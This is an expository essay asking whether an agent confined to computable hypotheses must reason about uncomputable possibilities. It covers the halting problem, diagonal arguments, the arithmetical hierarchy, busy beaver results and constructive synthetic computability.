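# Whether one must reason about uncomputable possibilities to know what is computable

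## What is the question, and what do "computable" and "uncomputable" mean?

Computability theory is the branch of mathematical logic that studies what step-by-step procedures can and cannot work out. It developed in the 1930s, when Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each defined such procedures exactly and each found questions that no procedure can answer. The best-known example is whether a computer program will ever finish, which no procedure can determine for every program. This creates a problem for an agent that wants to consider only those explanations of its observations that a computer could work out, because no procedure can identify those explanations in every case. Some people conclude that the agent must therefore reason about uncomputable possibilities, which conflates several different claims.

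### Two programs

Two short programs show the difficulty. Each takes a whole number as its input.

1. The doubling program multiplies the input by two, prints the result and stops.
2. The Goldbach program ignores its input and starts at the number 4. It tries all pairs of primes smaller than the current number (the same prime may occur twice) and checks whether some pair adds up to it. If a pair does, the program moves on to the next even number. If no pair does, it prints the number and stops.

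The doubling program clearly always stops. The Goldbach program stops only if some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach conjectured in a 1742 letter to Leonhard Euler that no such number exists, and nobody has proved it since, as Alvy's *La conjetura de Goldbach* recounts. The conjecture was still open in September 2026. Gaussianos' *El teorema de Goldbach-Euler* (2026) begins by explaining that the theorem in its title is a different result of Goldbach's, not the conjecture.

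People do, in effect, run the Goldbach program. *Gridbach* (Alvy, 2025) describes a project that tests the conjecture by distributed computing. Finding a counterexample would settle the question, but if none ever turns up, the search alone will never settle it, because a program that will stop at some forty-digit number behaves, for as long as anyone will watch, just like one that will never stop.

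### Programs, functions and the halting problem

A program is a finite set of instructions that a Turing machine could follow. A Turing machine is Turing's idealised computer, which reads and writes on an unlimited tape according to a fixed table of simple rules. A program is total if it halts with an output on every input, and partial if it runs forever on at least one. The doubling program is total. The Goldbach program is total if Goldbach's conjecture is false, because it then prints the same counterexample whatever the input, and partial if the conjecture is true.

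A function is computable if a single program halts on every input and outputs the function's value. Requiring a single program matters because, for any one value, some program simply prints it. For example, suppose a function is 1 everywhere if Goldbach's conjecture is true and 0 everywhere if it is false. This function is computable because either the program that always prints 1 or the program that always prints 0 computes it, even if nobody knows which. So in the strict sense, only an infinite family of questions can be uncomputable, never a single yes-or-no question.

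The halting problem is such a family. It asks, for any program and any input, whether that program ever stops on that input. A solution would have to meet the textbook standard for a decidable property that *What does "Undecidable" mean, anyway*, a newsletter article for programmers, quotes: a total program accepts every case that has the property and rejects every case that lacks it. Turing showed in 1936 that no program solves the halting problem. Whatever program someone offers as a halt-checker, there is some program and some input on which it gives the wrong answer or no answer. (The proof confronts the checker with a program that does the opposite of what the checker predicts.)

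Turing's theorem does not rule out settling individual cases. A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would show that the Goldbach program is partial, and the theorem would still hold. This is easy to forget. In *Coping with Undecidability*, the writer admits to having slid from "no program solves this in full generality" to "computers cannot solve this".

For an agent that wants computable hypotheses, the pressing task is to distinguish total programs, which halt on every input, from partial ones. This is no easier than the halting problem. Given any program P and input x, we can write a new program that ignores its own input and runs P on x. The new program is total exactly when P halts on x, so a program that could always tell total programs from partial ones would also solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

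Sorting total programs, which halt on every input, from partial ones is harder than the halting problem. A halting oracle is an imagined device that correctly answers every halting question about ordinary programs. It could settle Goldbach's conjecture by answering whether the Goldbach program halts. Even a halt detector too slow for practical use would be one of the greatest developments in mathematics, according to the newsletter Computer Things. Yet a program with access to a halting oracle still could not sort every total program from every partial one, because asking whether a program halts on every input amounts to asking infinitely many halting questions. Abram Demski, who writes on the foundations of artificial intelligence, describes an equally hard question, which is whether a computation that may revise its output forever eventually settles on an answer. Demski (2009) writes in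 *The Importance of Uncomputable Models* that halting is uncomputable, "but convergence is doubly so".

An agent's hypothesis class is the set of possible worlds or predictors to which the agent gives any credence. Anything outside the class has probability zero and stays at zero under the ordinary rules for updating on evidence. Theorists often include only computable hypotheses in the class. Legg's doctoral thesis (2008), for instance, is about how agents would behave optimally in unknown computable environments.

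In the simplest setting, a computable hypothesis is a total program that reads the observations so far and returns a probability for the next one. Suppose a predictor runs the Goldbach program until it halts, and then gives rain tomorrow a probability of 30 per cent. This predictor is a computable hypothesis only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, because otherwise the program never halts and the predictor never returns a probability. An agent that admits only total programs would therefore have to settle the conjecture before it could decide whether to admit this predictor.

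### Two theses about the limits of computation

Turing's theorem is about programs. To draw conclusions from it about what people, agents or machines can do, one must add a thesis about how programs relate to them. There are two such theses, and people often confuse them.

According to the Church–Turing thesis, a program can compute any function that a clerk could calculate by following explicit rules with pencil and paper, without insight or luck, given unlimited time and paper. *Coping with Undecidability* puts it informally as the claim that a Turing machine can do anything that is intuitively computable. The thesis is not a theorem, because "intuitively computable" is an everyday notion with no exact definition. The evidence for it is still very good, because Turing's machines, Church's lambda calculus and later attempts to define a mechanical method all picked out the same functions,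 despite being very different from each other.

The physical thesis is that a program can simulate every physical process in the universe, to whatever accuracy one asks for. This could be false while the Church–Turing thesis is true. Suppose prospectors found a mineral whose glow correctly showed whether any given program halts. The physical thesis would be false, but the Church–Turing thesis would be unaffected, because looking at a glow is not a method of calculation that a clerk could carry out from rules. On the standard model, quantum computers compute exactly the same functions as ordinary computers, only faster for some tasks, so they don't refute the physical thesis.

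Turing's theorem and the Church–Turing thesis together imply that no method of calculation solves the halting problem. The conclusion that no device of any kind could solve it requires the physical thesis as well. The two theses also differ in what could count against them. *Will AI Succeed?*, a draft of one side of a debate book, argues that computability is a logical or mathematical notion, so only a logical or mathematical argument can prove that something is not computable. That is right about functions, but we cannot determine by mathematics alone which functions nature follows.

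### Four meanings of "uncomputable possibility"

The phrase "uncomputable possibilities" can refer to programs that may never answer, such as the Goldbach program. That program is a few lines of text. A computer can carry out every step of it, and can also run forever if the program never stops, so "uncomputable" is a loose word here. People use it because there is no general way to compute whether a program will answer.

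"Uncomputable" can also describe a function that no program computes. The halting function, for example, takes a program and an input and has the value 1 if the program stops on that input and 0 if it does not. It is easy to define, but no program gives all its values. Demski (2007), in *Why Turing Machines Aren't the Most General Type of Model*, calls such things definable but not computable. His own example, the set of all numbers that a program of less than 100 kilobytes can print, is in fact computable. There are finitely many programs of that size, so the set is finite, and some program prints it from a list written into its code. Nobody could identify that program, and as Demski points out, one cannot collect the numbers by running all the small programs, because one never knows which of the silent ones are stuck in a loop and which are merely slow. The general rule that takes any size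 limit and gives the list for that limit is uncomputable.

A third use of the phrase is for a world whose laws no program can simulate, such as a universe that contained the glowing mineral. A computable world requires that a program can work out the probabilities, so randomness alone does not make a world uncomputable in this sense. A fair coin tossed forever will, with probability one, produce a sequence that no program generates, yet a very short program gives the correct probability, one half, for each toss. Whoever builds the theory can choose whether to allow for uncomputable worlds as well. A commenter on the blog post *Computability in Artificial Intelligence*, who listed several ways to formalise the subject, gave "a computable world" and "some uncomputable world" as separate options.

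Finally, there are statements that no program can settle in general. A mathematician would try to derive "The Goldbach program never halts" from axioms, but the derivation may not exist. Demski (2009), in *prior over assertions*, notes that a set of axioms may never prove or disprove a given statement, and that no algorithm is guaranteed to reveal when this is so. In *The Importance of Uncomputable Models*, he argues that everyday thought is full of such statements. To regard a bubble or a planet as a stable object is to hold that its parts will keep returning to the same arrangement indefinitely, which no finite amount of simulation can establish. He concedes that in practice people care whether the object returns to its state soon, which a program can check, and he calls this probably the weakest point in his argument.

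### The argument

With these meanings apart, the reasoning from the first paragraph looks like this:

1. An agent restricted to computable hypotheses must tell which candidates are computable.
2. No program sorts the computable candidates from the others.
3. So the agent must entertain candidates that may not be computable.
4. So the agent must reason about the uncomputable.

The four-step argument above, from the sorting problem to the uncomputable, is a reconstruction from several texts, none of which sets out all four steps. In *is induction unformalizable?*, Wei Dai (2005) objected that an agent with a computable prior would keep denying that halting oracles exist, however well an alien black box performed as one. Demski remarked in his 2007 post that most theories that confine an AI to computable models are themselves uncomputable, so the AI could not comprehend its own design. In 2009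 the two discussed the question on a mailing list called one-logic. They criticized the Solomonoff prior, a mixture of predictors that gives more weight to those with shorter programs. In *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, Dai (2009) agreed with Demski that there is no reason to assume the universe is computable.

Step 3 needs an assumption that the list omits, that the agent can do no more than a program can. An agent with a suitable oracle could sort its candidates and would have no doubtful ones left to consider. For agents that calculate by rules, the Church–Turing thesis supplies this assumption. The larger problem is that step 4 uses "uncomputable" without specifying which meaning is intended.

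If it means a program that may never answer, step 4 follows but establishes very little. The agent has to keep considering the slow weather forecaster without knowing whether it will ever produce a forecast, and programmers routinely deal with the same uncertainty about their programs.

If it means a function that no program computes, step 4 does not follow. Every candidate the agent considers is a program. A candidate that turns out to be partial gives no value on some inputs, but it does not thereby compute the halting function. The rule for sorting the candidates, which has the value 1 for total programs and 0 for partial ones, is uncomputable, and an agent that resolves to admit exactly the total programs has referred to that rule. But a program can print this resolution and draw inferences from it without being able to apply the rule to every case. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and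 rationality, made a similar point in the one-logic thread. He replied to Dai that someone's reasoning can be entirely computable even when the systems it concerns are not.

If "uncomputable" describes a world, step 4 makes a much stronger claim, because it requires the agent to give some credence to a universe whose laws no program can simulate. The first three steps establish that the agent will meet programs it cannot classify, but they don't concern laws of nature. A program that stops producing output is a poor model of uncomputable physics. At most, it models a world in which the observations stop, and a program can simulate that world by stopping its output too. Getting from the sorting problem to uncomputable physics requires a further premise, for example that the physical thesis may be false and that experience could count against it. Dai's black box is an attempt to supply that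 premise, and it doesn't depend on the difficulty of sorting programs.

The argument is most plausible when "uncomputable" refers to statements. The agent must then take some attitude towards claims like "this candidate is total" with no guarantee that it will ever settle them. This requires a way to weigh unproved mathematical claims, which is more than just keeping programs that have produced no output under consideration. Still, "reasoning about the uncomputable" is an odd description of this, because each claim is about a program and has a true answer that some program prints. Demski made a related observation to Dai in the same thread, that for every truth some computable logic outputs that statement, and the difficulty is knowing which axioms are true.

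Premise 1 is questionable whichever meaning one picks. An agent can hold only computable hypotheses without sorting anything if its designer gives it a list of programs already known to be total, one that includes the doubling program and leaves out the Goldbach program. No candidate on such a list is in doubt, so step 3 does not apply. How limiting this approach is depends on how many computable hypotheses the list has to omit.

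## Can all computable hypotheses be listed without listing anything else?

A designer's list of total programs could even be infinite, as long as some program prints its entries one by one. But a short proof shows that no such list covers every computable hypothesis. If one did, the agent would miss none of them and never meet a doubtful case.

### The diagonal argument

The simplest kind of hypothesis is a function that gives 0 or 1 for every whole number. We can read it as a weather forecast, with 1 for rain on day n and 0 for a dry day. Suppose a program L prints an endless list of total programs f0, f1, f2, ..., each of which outputs only 0s and 1s. The list might begin like this:

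| Program | Day 0 | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f0: always dry | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f1: rain on odd days | 0 | **1** | 0 | 1 |
| f2: rain on prime days | 0 | 0 | **1** | 1 |
| f3: rain on square days | 1 | 1 | 0 | **0** |
| g: the diagonal, reversed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The bottom row reverses the bold entries, so g(n) = 1 − fn(n). The proof then runs as follows:

1. A program can compute g. Given n, it runs L until L has printed fn, runs fn on the input n, and reverses the answer.
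2. This program always halts. L reaches fn sooner or later because the list is endless, and fn halts on n because every program on the list is total.
3. The function g differs from f0 on day 0, from f1 on day 1, and in general from fn on day n.
4. So g is a computable function that the list omits.

Adding g to the top of the list does not help, because the new list has its own diagonal, and reversing that gives another missing function. Every list of total programs therefore omits infinitely many computable functions. The argument also works for programs that output numbers other than 0 and 1, if we let g(n) be 1 when fn(n) is 0, and 0 otherwise. Hilary Putnam used the same construction to show a limit of machines that learn to predict.

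It is easy to list all programs, total and partial together. Programs are finite texts, so a program can print them in order of length. This list covers every computable function. Applying the diagonal construction to it yields a program G that is itself on the list, say as number d. On input d, G must finish computing its own answer before it can reverse it. No answer is the reverse of itself, so G never halts on d. This makes G partial, so there is no contradiction.

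The exact consequence is that any program that lists every computable function must also list partial programs. In fact it must list infinitely many. If there were only finitely many, then a second program, with their positions written into it, could skip them and print the rest, and that would be a complete list of total programs. (The second program would exist even if nobody knew the positions.)

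No program can list all the total programs without also listing partial ones. This is a stronger result than the failure to sort total programs from partial ones, because a program can sometimes list things that no program can sort. For example, we can list the programs that halt on the input 0 by running the first program for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three, and so on, printing each program when it halts. This procedure eventually prints every program that halts on 0, although no program can determine in every case whether a given program will halt.

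This is the most that anyone can prove of the four-step argument for reasoning about the uncomputable. The third step, that the agent must entertain candidates that may not be computable, becomes a theorem if a program generates the agent's hypotheses and they include every computable one. The theorem is slightly stronger than that step, since infinitely many of the candidates are partial, whether or not the agent can tell which. But these candidates are programs that may never answer, like the Goldbach program, and not uncomputable functions. L, G and every entry on the list are programs, and the function that the list omits is computable too. Demski remarks in *Why Turing Machines Aren't the Most General Type of Model* that theories confining an AI to computable models tend to be uncomputable themselves. The theorem gives a precise reason for this, which is that no program can list all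 the total programs and nothing else.

### How hard it is to tell that a program is total

Logicians grade questions of this kind by the arithmetical hierarchy. The grade of a claim depends on how often "there is" and "for every" alternate before one arrives at something that a program can check in finite time. Only the lowest levels matter here:

| Claim about a program P | Written out | Level |
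|---|---|---|
| P halts on the input x | There is a step at which P stops | Σ1 |
| P never halts on x | At every step, P is still running | Π1 |
| P is partial | There is an input on which, at every step, P is still running | Σ2 |
| P is total | For every input there is a step at which P stops | Π2 |

Halting is semidecidable, meaning a program can confirm that another program halts by running it until it stops, but may wait forever if it never does. A program can refute any false Π1 claim, but may run forever on a true one. Goldbach's conjecture is a Π1 claim because a program could refute it by finding a single even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes.

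We cannot confirm that P is total by watching it halt on one input after another, because there is always a next input. We also cannot refute it by watching P run, because a program that has not halted may just be slow. A halting oracle removes only the second difficulty. If we ask it about each input in turn, it will eventually answer "no" if P is partial, but if P is total it will keep answering "yes" forever. Similarly, an ordinary computer checking even numbers one by one could find a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, if one exists, but could never confirm the conjecture.

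Totality is also as hard to decide as any other claim of the form "for every n there is an s such that ...", where a program can check the part that follows. Logicians call such problems Π2-complete. For any claim of this form, there is a program that takes n and tries s = 0, 1, 2, ... until one works, and this program is total exactly when the claim is true. For example, the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, is true exactly when the program that takes n and searches for such a pair above n is total.

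Demski asks whether a computation that can keep revising its answer forever converges. It converges if there is a time such that the answer stays the same at every later time, so the question has the same form as partiality in the table.

Allowing a method to revise its answer helps a little. A claim is refutable in the limit if some method settles permanently on "no" exactly when the claim is false, even if nothing ever indicates that it has settled. The claim that P is total is refutable in this sense. The method runs P on all inputs in turn and keeps a pointer at the smallest input on which P has not yet halted. It answers "no", except for a single "yes" whenever the pointer moves up. If P is partial, the pointer gets stuck and the answer stays "no", while if P is total, the pointer keeps moving and "yes" keeps coming back.

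But totality is not verifiable in the limit, meaning that no method settles on "yes" for good exactly when a program is total. Suppose M were such a method. By a standard trick, we can write a program P that has access to its own text. On input n, P applies M to that text and halts once M has answered "no" n times. If M settles on "yes", it answers "no" only finitely many times, so P runs forever on large inputs and M is wrong. If M does not settle on "yes", it answers "no" infinitely many times, so P halts on every input and M is wrong again.

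An agent that watches its candidates in this way can eventually settle on a correct "no" for each partial program, though it won't know that its verdict is final. No method lets it settle on "yes" for all total programs and no others.

### Which oracles could make the list

The diagonal argument applies to lists that a program can print on its own. A program can list exactly the computable functions if it can consult a strong enough oracle, meaning a source of correct answers to some fixed infinite family of questions. *Degrees in Which the Recursive Sets Are Uniformly Recursive* (Jockusch, 1972) proves that an oracle A is strong enough if and only if the halting problem for programs that consult A is at least as hard as totality.

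A halting oracle meets this condition, so it can list the computable functions even though it cannot decide which programs are total. Some strictly weaker oracles also meet it.

D. A. Martin proved that an oracle meets Jockusch's condition exactly when it lets us compute a function h that eventually exceeds every computable function. The construction uses h to set time limits. The list has one entry for each program P and each whole number i. On input n, the entry runs P on every input m from 0 to n, allowing i + h(m) steps for each. If P finishes every run within its limit, the entry gives P's answer for n. Otherwise, it gives 0.

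Every entry computes a computable function. If P never misses a deadline, it is total and the entry agrees with it everywhere. If P misses one, the entry gives 0 from that input onwards, so a program can compute the same function by storing the finitely many earlier values in a table. Every computable function also appears on the list. If P is total, the number of steps it takes on n is a computable function of n, so h eventually exceeds it, and a large enough i makes the deadline long enough on the finitely many inputs before that.

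Each entry consults the oracle, and although some ordinary program computes the same function, we may not know which. It is P if P never misses a deadline, and otherwise a finite table followed by zeros. Jockusch proved that no construction using only a halting oracle avoids this problem. Such a construction can list the computable functions, but it cannot print an ordinary total program for each of them without also printing something else.

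Jockusch also found weaker oracles that cover all the computable 0/1 functions, but only along with uncomputable ones. One kind of oracle answers every question in arithmetic with "true" or "false", consistently with the standard axioms but not always correctly. Using it, we can go through all the programs and fill every gap, where a program would run forever, with a 0 or a 1. This produces every computable 0/1 function. It also produces uncomputable ones, because some partial programs, such as the diagonal program G, have gaps that no total program can fill. Any total program T has some number t on the list of all programs, and since T halts on t, G halts there too and gives a different answer.

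So the list can include uncomputable functions, but only if the agent has an oracle and requires an answer where a program gives none. An agent without an oracle that leaves those outputs undefined lists only programs.

### Languages in which every program halts

An agent without an oracle has to accept either partial programs or an incomplete list. The second option is practical because many programming languages allow only programs that halt.

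The best-known example is the language of primitive recursive functions. It allows a program to repeat an instruction, but only if the number of repetitions is fixed before the loop begins. A program can check from the text alone whether another program obeys this rule, so it can list all the programs that do. The language covers addition, multiplication (repeated addition), exponentiation (repeated multiplication) and every further operation in the series. But it does not cover a version of the Ackermann function that takes n and applies the nth operation in the series to n and n. That function is computable, but it grows faster than any function in the language.

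A richer kind of loop does not repair this. According to the lecture notes *Computability theory*, the problem comes from defining only total functions, so more complicated forms of recursion do not solve it. Whatever the new rules are, if every program that obeys them halts and a program can check whether a given program obeys them, then a program can list everything in the language, and by the diagonal argument g is missing from that list.

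One function always missing from the language is its own interpreter, the program that takes n and x and returns the result of running the nth program on x. The interpreter is computable, since one can look up the nth program and run it. But if the language contained it, a programmer could give it the same number for both inputs, reverse the answer and obtain g. This applies to any language that can express those two small steps, as any useful language can.

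We can make a smaller list of the polynomial-time functions, which a program can compute in a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of the input's length. We list each program with each such time limit and make it output 0 if the time runs out. Every program with a limit is total, and every polynomial-time function appears on the list. This is Jockusch's method with computable deadlines. The list again leaves out the interpreter, along with every function that requires exponential time.

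Other languages use types to guarantee halting. Types are labels that restrict how one may combine the parts of a program. A checker examines them before the program runs, and in a "strongly normalizing" language every program that passes will halt. A few days before he published *The Importance of Uncomputable Models*, Demski noted on the same blog that no such language can express every computable function if its type-checking is decidable. He reasoned that the checker would otherwise solve the halting problem. This doesn't quite follow, because a checker might reject one program that halts and accept another that computes the same function, but the diagonal argument does prove his conclusion. He also observed that adding more elaborate types to such a language makes programs shorter and lets them compute functions that they previously could not.

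How much an agent gives up depends on the language. The loss is considerable with polynomial time, but with primitive recursion it is hard to think of a practical case where it would matter. Any function that a program can compute in a primitive recursive number of steps is itself primitive recursive, and that number can be as large as a tower of n twos (2 to the 2 to the 2, and so on) on input n. So for any function that the language omits, every program that computes it takes longer than this on infinitely many inputs. An agent with a primitive recursive list would never meet a doubtful candidate, and it would miss only hypotheses that are hopelessly slow to run. This is a serious objection to the claim that an agent *must* consider programs that may never answer, since it must do so only if it insists on covering every computable hypothesis.

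### Busy beavers

Suppose an agent does insist, and has to work out which of its candidates halt. How far can anyone get? The best evidence comes from a competition that the mathematician Tibor Radó invented in 1962. Take all the Turing machines with n states (a state is one row in the machine's table of rules) that write only 0s and 1s, and start each of them on a tape filled with 0s. Some of them halt and some run forever. BB(n), the nth busy beaver number, is the largest number of steps that any of the halting ones takes. (Some authors use BB for Radó's original score, which was the number of 1s left on the tape, and write S(n) for the number of steps.)

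Anyone who knew BB(n) could solve the halting problem for every n-state machine that starts on this tape. They would run the machine for BB(n) steps, and if it was still running, it would never halt. So no program computes BB(n) for every n, although people can find individual values. Deciding whether a machine halts from one starting tape is easier than deciding totality, which concerns every possible input. BB(n) eventually exceeds every computable function, so its values could serve as the deadlines in Jockusch's construction and help in designing bets against agents that rule out uncomputable worlds.

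Finding a machine that runs for a long time and then halts gives a lower bound on BB(n). The hard part is showing that no other halting machine runs longer. Aaronson explains in *Busy Beaver Updates* that you could have the correct value without knowing it, because some machines still running might yet halt. Ruling that out requires a proof for each machine that never halts, and no systematic method finds all such proofs.

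The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Radó wrote in 1963 that the four-state case seemed "entirely hopeless", and Allen Brady published a proof of its value twenty years later. His program left some machines undecided, so he went through long printouts of their behaviour and determined "to the author's satisfaction" that none would ever halt. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Brady predicted the following year that nobody would ever prove this was the maximum.

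An online group, the Busy Beaver Challenge, proved it in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof. There are almost 17 trillion five-state machines, but many differ only in rules they never use. The group therefore started with a machine that had no rules and added a rule only when a machine needed one, making a separate machine for each possible rule. This left 181,385,789 machines, of which 48,379,894 halt and 133,005,895 do not.

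One can show that a machine never halts by finding a collection of situations that includes its starting situation, that no step leads out of, and in which the machine never halts. A situation consists of the tape, the machine's position on it and its current state. Suppose a machine only moves right and writes 1s. The situations with a block of 1s behind the machine and 0s everywhere else form such a collection. The group wrote programs, called deciders, that search for patterns of this kind. A decider always finishes and returns "halts", "never halts" or "unknown".

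The decider that detects repeating behaviour identified 126,994,099 of the non-halting machines, and a second one identified about six million more. Other methods reduced the remaining 6,654 to 13 machines that needed individual proofs. One of these 13 behaves chaotically for more than 10^51 steps before it enters a loop, so nobody could have found the loop by running the machine. Another required a proof of almost 7,000 lines.

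A contributor known as mxdys combined all this in the proof assistant Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Every program in Coq's own programming language halts, so the group used only total programs and finite proofs to determine, for every five-state machine, whether it halts. Blanchard and colleagues report that the whole check takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly bulletin on the group's wiki, the ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing has accepted the paper.

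The six-state case is much harder, because some of the machines that halt run too long for any computer to follow step by step. In June 2025, Quanta Magazine (2025) reported, a contributor set a new record for the lower bound on BB(6) and broke it nine days later. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* identifies the contributor as mxdys and gives the current bound, still the record in autumn 2026, as 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10. The double arrow stands for a tower of powers: 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10. The bound is therefore a tower of tens whose height is a second tower of tens, whose height is a third, about eight tens high.

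The machines that seem never to halt are the larger obstacle. One of them, Antihydra, in effect starts with 8 and repeatedly replaces an even number x with 3x/2 and an odd number x with (3x − 1)/2, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. It halts if the odd numbers ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. Blanchard and colleagues cite an estimate that the chance of this is less than 1 in 10^224,000,000, but the estimate treats the sequence as random, and nobody has proved that Antihydra never halts. The problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, which is notoriously difficult. According to BusyBeaverWiki, 1,303 six-state machines remained undecided on 30 October 2026, or 608 if equivalent machines are counted once. Blanchard and colleagues predict, in what they call a long-standing tradition, that nobody will ever prove the value of BB(6).

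Machines with more states can encode famous problems. One version of the Goldbach program has 25 states, so any proof of the value of BB(25) would also settle Goldbach's conjecture.

There are also machines for which the standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle whether they halt. I'll call these axioms ZF, since adding the axiom of choice to get ZFC makes no difference here. One such machine runs a program that searches all the proofs in ZF and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the program never halts. But a proof in ZF that it never halts would also prove that ZF is consistent, and Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

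Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, built the first explicit machine whose halting can be neither proved nor disproved in ZFC. It had 7,910 states and relied on a result of Harvey Friedman's that has no published proof. By August 2025 others had reduced the number of states to 432. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists four new records within eleven days in October 2026, and the smallest known machine now has 215 states. Vladimir Reshetnikov found it and formalised the proof with the help of the AI model Claude.

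An agent that relies on ZF alone could therefore have among its candidates a 215-state machine that runs forever, and never be able to prove that it does. This cannot happen with five-state machines, because the proof of BB(5) can be carried out in ZF. The smallest number of states at which it does happen is from 6 to 215, and Aaronson has conjectured that it is at most 20.

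## Can the limits of computation be proved without assuming that anything uncomputable exists?

The proof of Turing's theorem does not require an uncomputable object to exist. Textbooks often state the theorem as a fact about one function, saying that the halting function exists and no program computes it. This wording seems to presuppose an uncomputable object, so that anyone who uses the theorem to show the limits of computation would already have to reason about the uncomputable.

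### The proof

Suppose someone offers a program H as a halt-checker. H reads the text of a program and an input for it, and its possible answers are "halts" and "runs forever". From H one can write another program, D, which works as follows:

1. D reads the text of a program P.
2. It runs H to find out whether P halts when P's input is its own text.
3. If H answers "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "runs forever", D stops.

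Now run D on its own text. If H answers that this run halts, D loops forever, so H is wrong. If H answers that the run goes on forever, D halts, so H is wrong again. If H never answers, D never halts either, and H has failed to classify the run.

So for every program H there is a program D on which H fails, and D is easy to write given H. The proof doesn't mention any function that classifies every program correctly. Many textbooks phrase it as a proof by contradiction, in which one assumes that H always answers correctly and derives an absurdity. Even mathematicians who distrust proofs by contradiction accept this one, because refuting an assumption means deriving an absurdity from it. They object to proving that a thing exists by refuting the claim that it doesn't.

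If H never gives a wrong answer, it must give no answer about D run on its own text, and D therefore runs forever on that input. Anyone who knows that H is never wrong can work this out, although H cannot output it. They could add the missing answer to H, but the improved checker would give no answer about its own version of D.

Weak systems of arithmetic are enough for the argument, because programs and the records of their runs are finite texts that one can code as whole numbers. "P halts on x" then becomes the claim that some number codes a complete run of P on x. One of these systems is RCA0, which logicians use as a base for measuring the strength of theorems. Its axioms guarantee only those sets of numbers that a program can compute from sets already given, so RCA0 is consistent with every set being computable. *Low-like basis theorems for Ramsey's theorem for pairs in first-order arithmetic*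 (2026) defines inside RCA0 what it means for one set to be computable from another, and also works with sets that are merely definable, meaning that a formula describes them. RCA0 proves that no program solves the halting problem, but it does not prove that a set of all halting programs exists.

A program can check the proof too. Forster's doctoral thesis, *Computability in Constructive Type Theory*, gives a machine-checked account of computability theory in Coq, the proof assistant also used to check the value of BB(5). *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) uses a different approach, based on Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to find a method for telling whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers.

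### Mathematics in which every function is computable

A sceptic might reply that the halting function exists whether or not the proof mentions it. One way to find out how much depends on its existence is to do mathematics without assuming it. A school around Andrei Markov began doing so in the early 1950s, and *The Constructivist School of Markov* (2025) surveys the school's aims and its results about the real numbers.

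Markov's mathematics was constructive. Constructive mathematicians, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* explains, read "there exists" strictly as "we can construct". They are just as strict about "or": a proof of "A or B" has to show which. Markov's school took constructions to be programs. Logicians now express this idea by an axiom, Church's thesis or CT, which concerns functions from whole numbers to whole numbers:

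*For every function f there is a program e such that, for every n, e halts on n and outputs f(n).*

Yamada (2020), in *Game semantics of Martin-Löf type theory, part III*, warns that CT, despite its name, is not the Church–Turing thesis. The Church–Turing thesis allows functions that no clerk could calculate, but CT rules them out.

The halting theorem still holds under CT, because its proof is about programs and uses only steps that constructive mathematicians accept. The theorem shows that no program gives the value 1 for every halting program and 0 for the rest. Under CT every function has a program that computes it, so no function does this either. Classical mathematicians believe that the halting function exists but that no program computes it, while followers of Markov deny that it exists.

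Kirst (2025), in *Applied Synthetic Computability Theory*, explains how classical mathematics obtains the function. A rule pairs each program with 1 if it halts and with 0 if it does not. No program gets both values, and every program gets at least one by the law of excluded middle (any statement or its negation is true). By the principle of unique choice, any rule that pairs each input with exactly one value gives a function. CT would then imply that some program computes this function, which contradicts the halting theorem. So anyone who accepts CT must give up either excluded middle or unique choice, and Markov's school gave up excluded middle.

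This does not commit them to saying that some programs neither halt nor run forever. Running forever means not halting, so a program that did neither would both not halt and not not halt, which is a contradiction in constructive logic too. Bauer makes the same point about truth values in *First Steps in Synthetic Computability Theory*. There is no third value besides true and false, but no general procedure can tell which of the two a statement has. The general claim that every program halts or runs forever fails because a constructive proof of it would contain a method for telling which, and that method would be a halt-checker.

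A related assumption is the limited principle of omniscience, or LPO, which states that any infinite sequence of 0s and 1s either consists entirely of 0s or contains a 1. If we write 0 for each step at which a program is still running and 1 for the step at which it stops, LPO implies that the program either runs forever or halts. No algorithm can decide in finite time which case holds for every sequence, which is why the constructive mathematician Errett Bishop spoke of "omniscience", according to *Linear Systems and Eigenvectors in Constructive Mathematics* (2026). Markov accepted a weaker assumption, now known as Markov's principle, which states that if it is impossible for a program to run forever, then it halts. The justification is that one can run the program and wait for it to halt, even without knowing how long that will take.

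### Synthetic computability

If every function is computable, one can do computability theory without checking at each step that some program computes the function. Bauer's 2006 paper develops the theory in this "synthetic" style, following Fred Richman, without mentioning Turing machines. A set of whole numbers is listable if some function runs through its members one after another, and the paper's central axiom states that one can list all the listable sets as W0, W1, W2 and so on. This is false in ordinary set theory, because every set of whole numbers is listable there and Georg Cantor proved that one cannot list them all. In Bauer's setting, the axiom takes the place of the fact that one can list all programs.

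Let K be the set of all numbers n that belong to Wn. If the numbers outside K formed a listable set, that set would be Wm for some m, and m would belong to K exactly if it did not. So the numbers outside K do not form a listable set, and no function can decide membership of K. This is the halting theorem, with K in place of the set of programs that halt on their own text. The theorem that no program can list all the computable functions and nothing else becomes Cantor's result that one cannot list all functions on the whole numbers.

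Bauer's theory includes an axiom that contradicts excluded middle, but the theory is as consistent as the rest of mathematics because it has a model. The model is the effective topos, a mathematical universe with computability built in.

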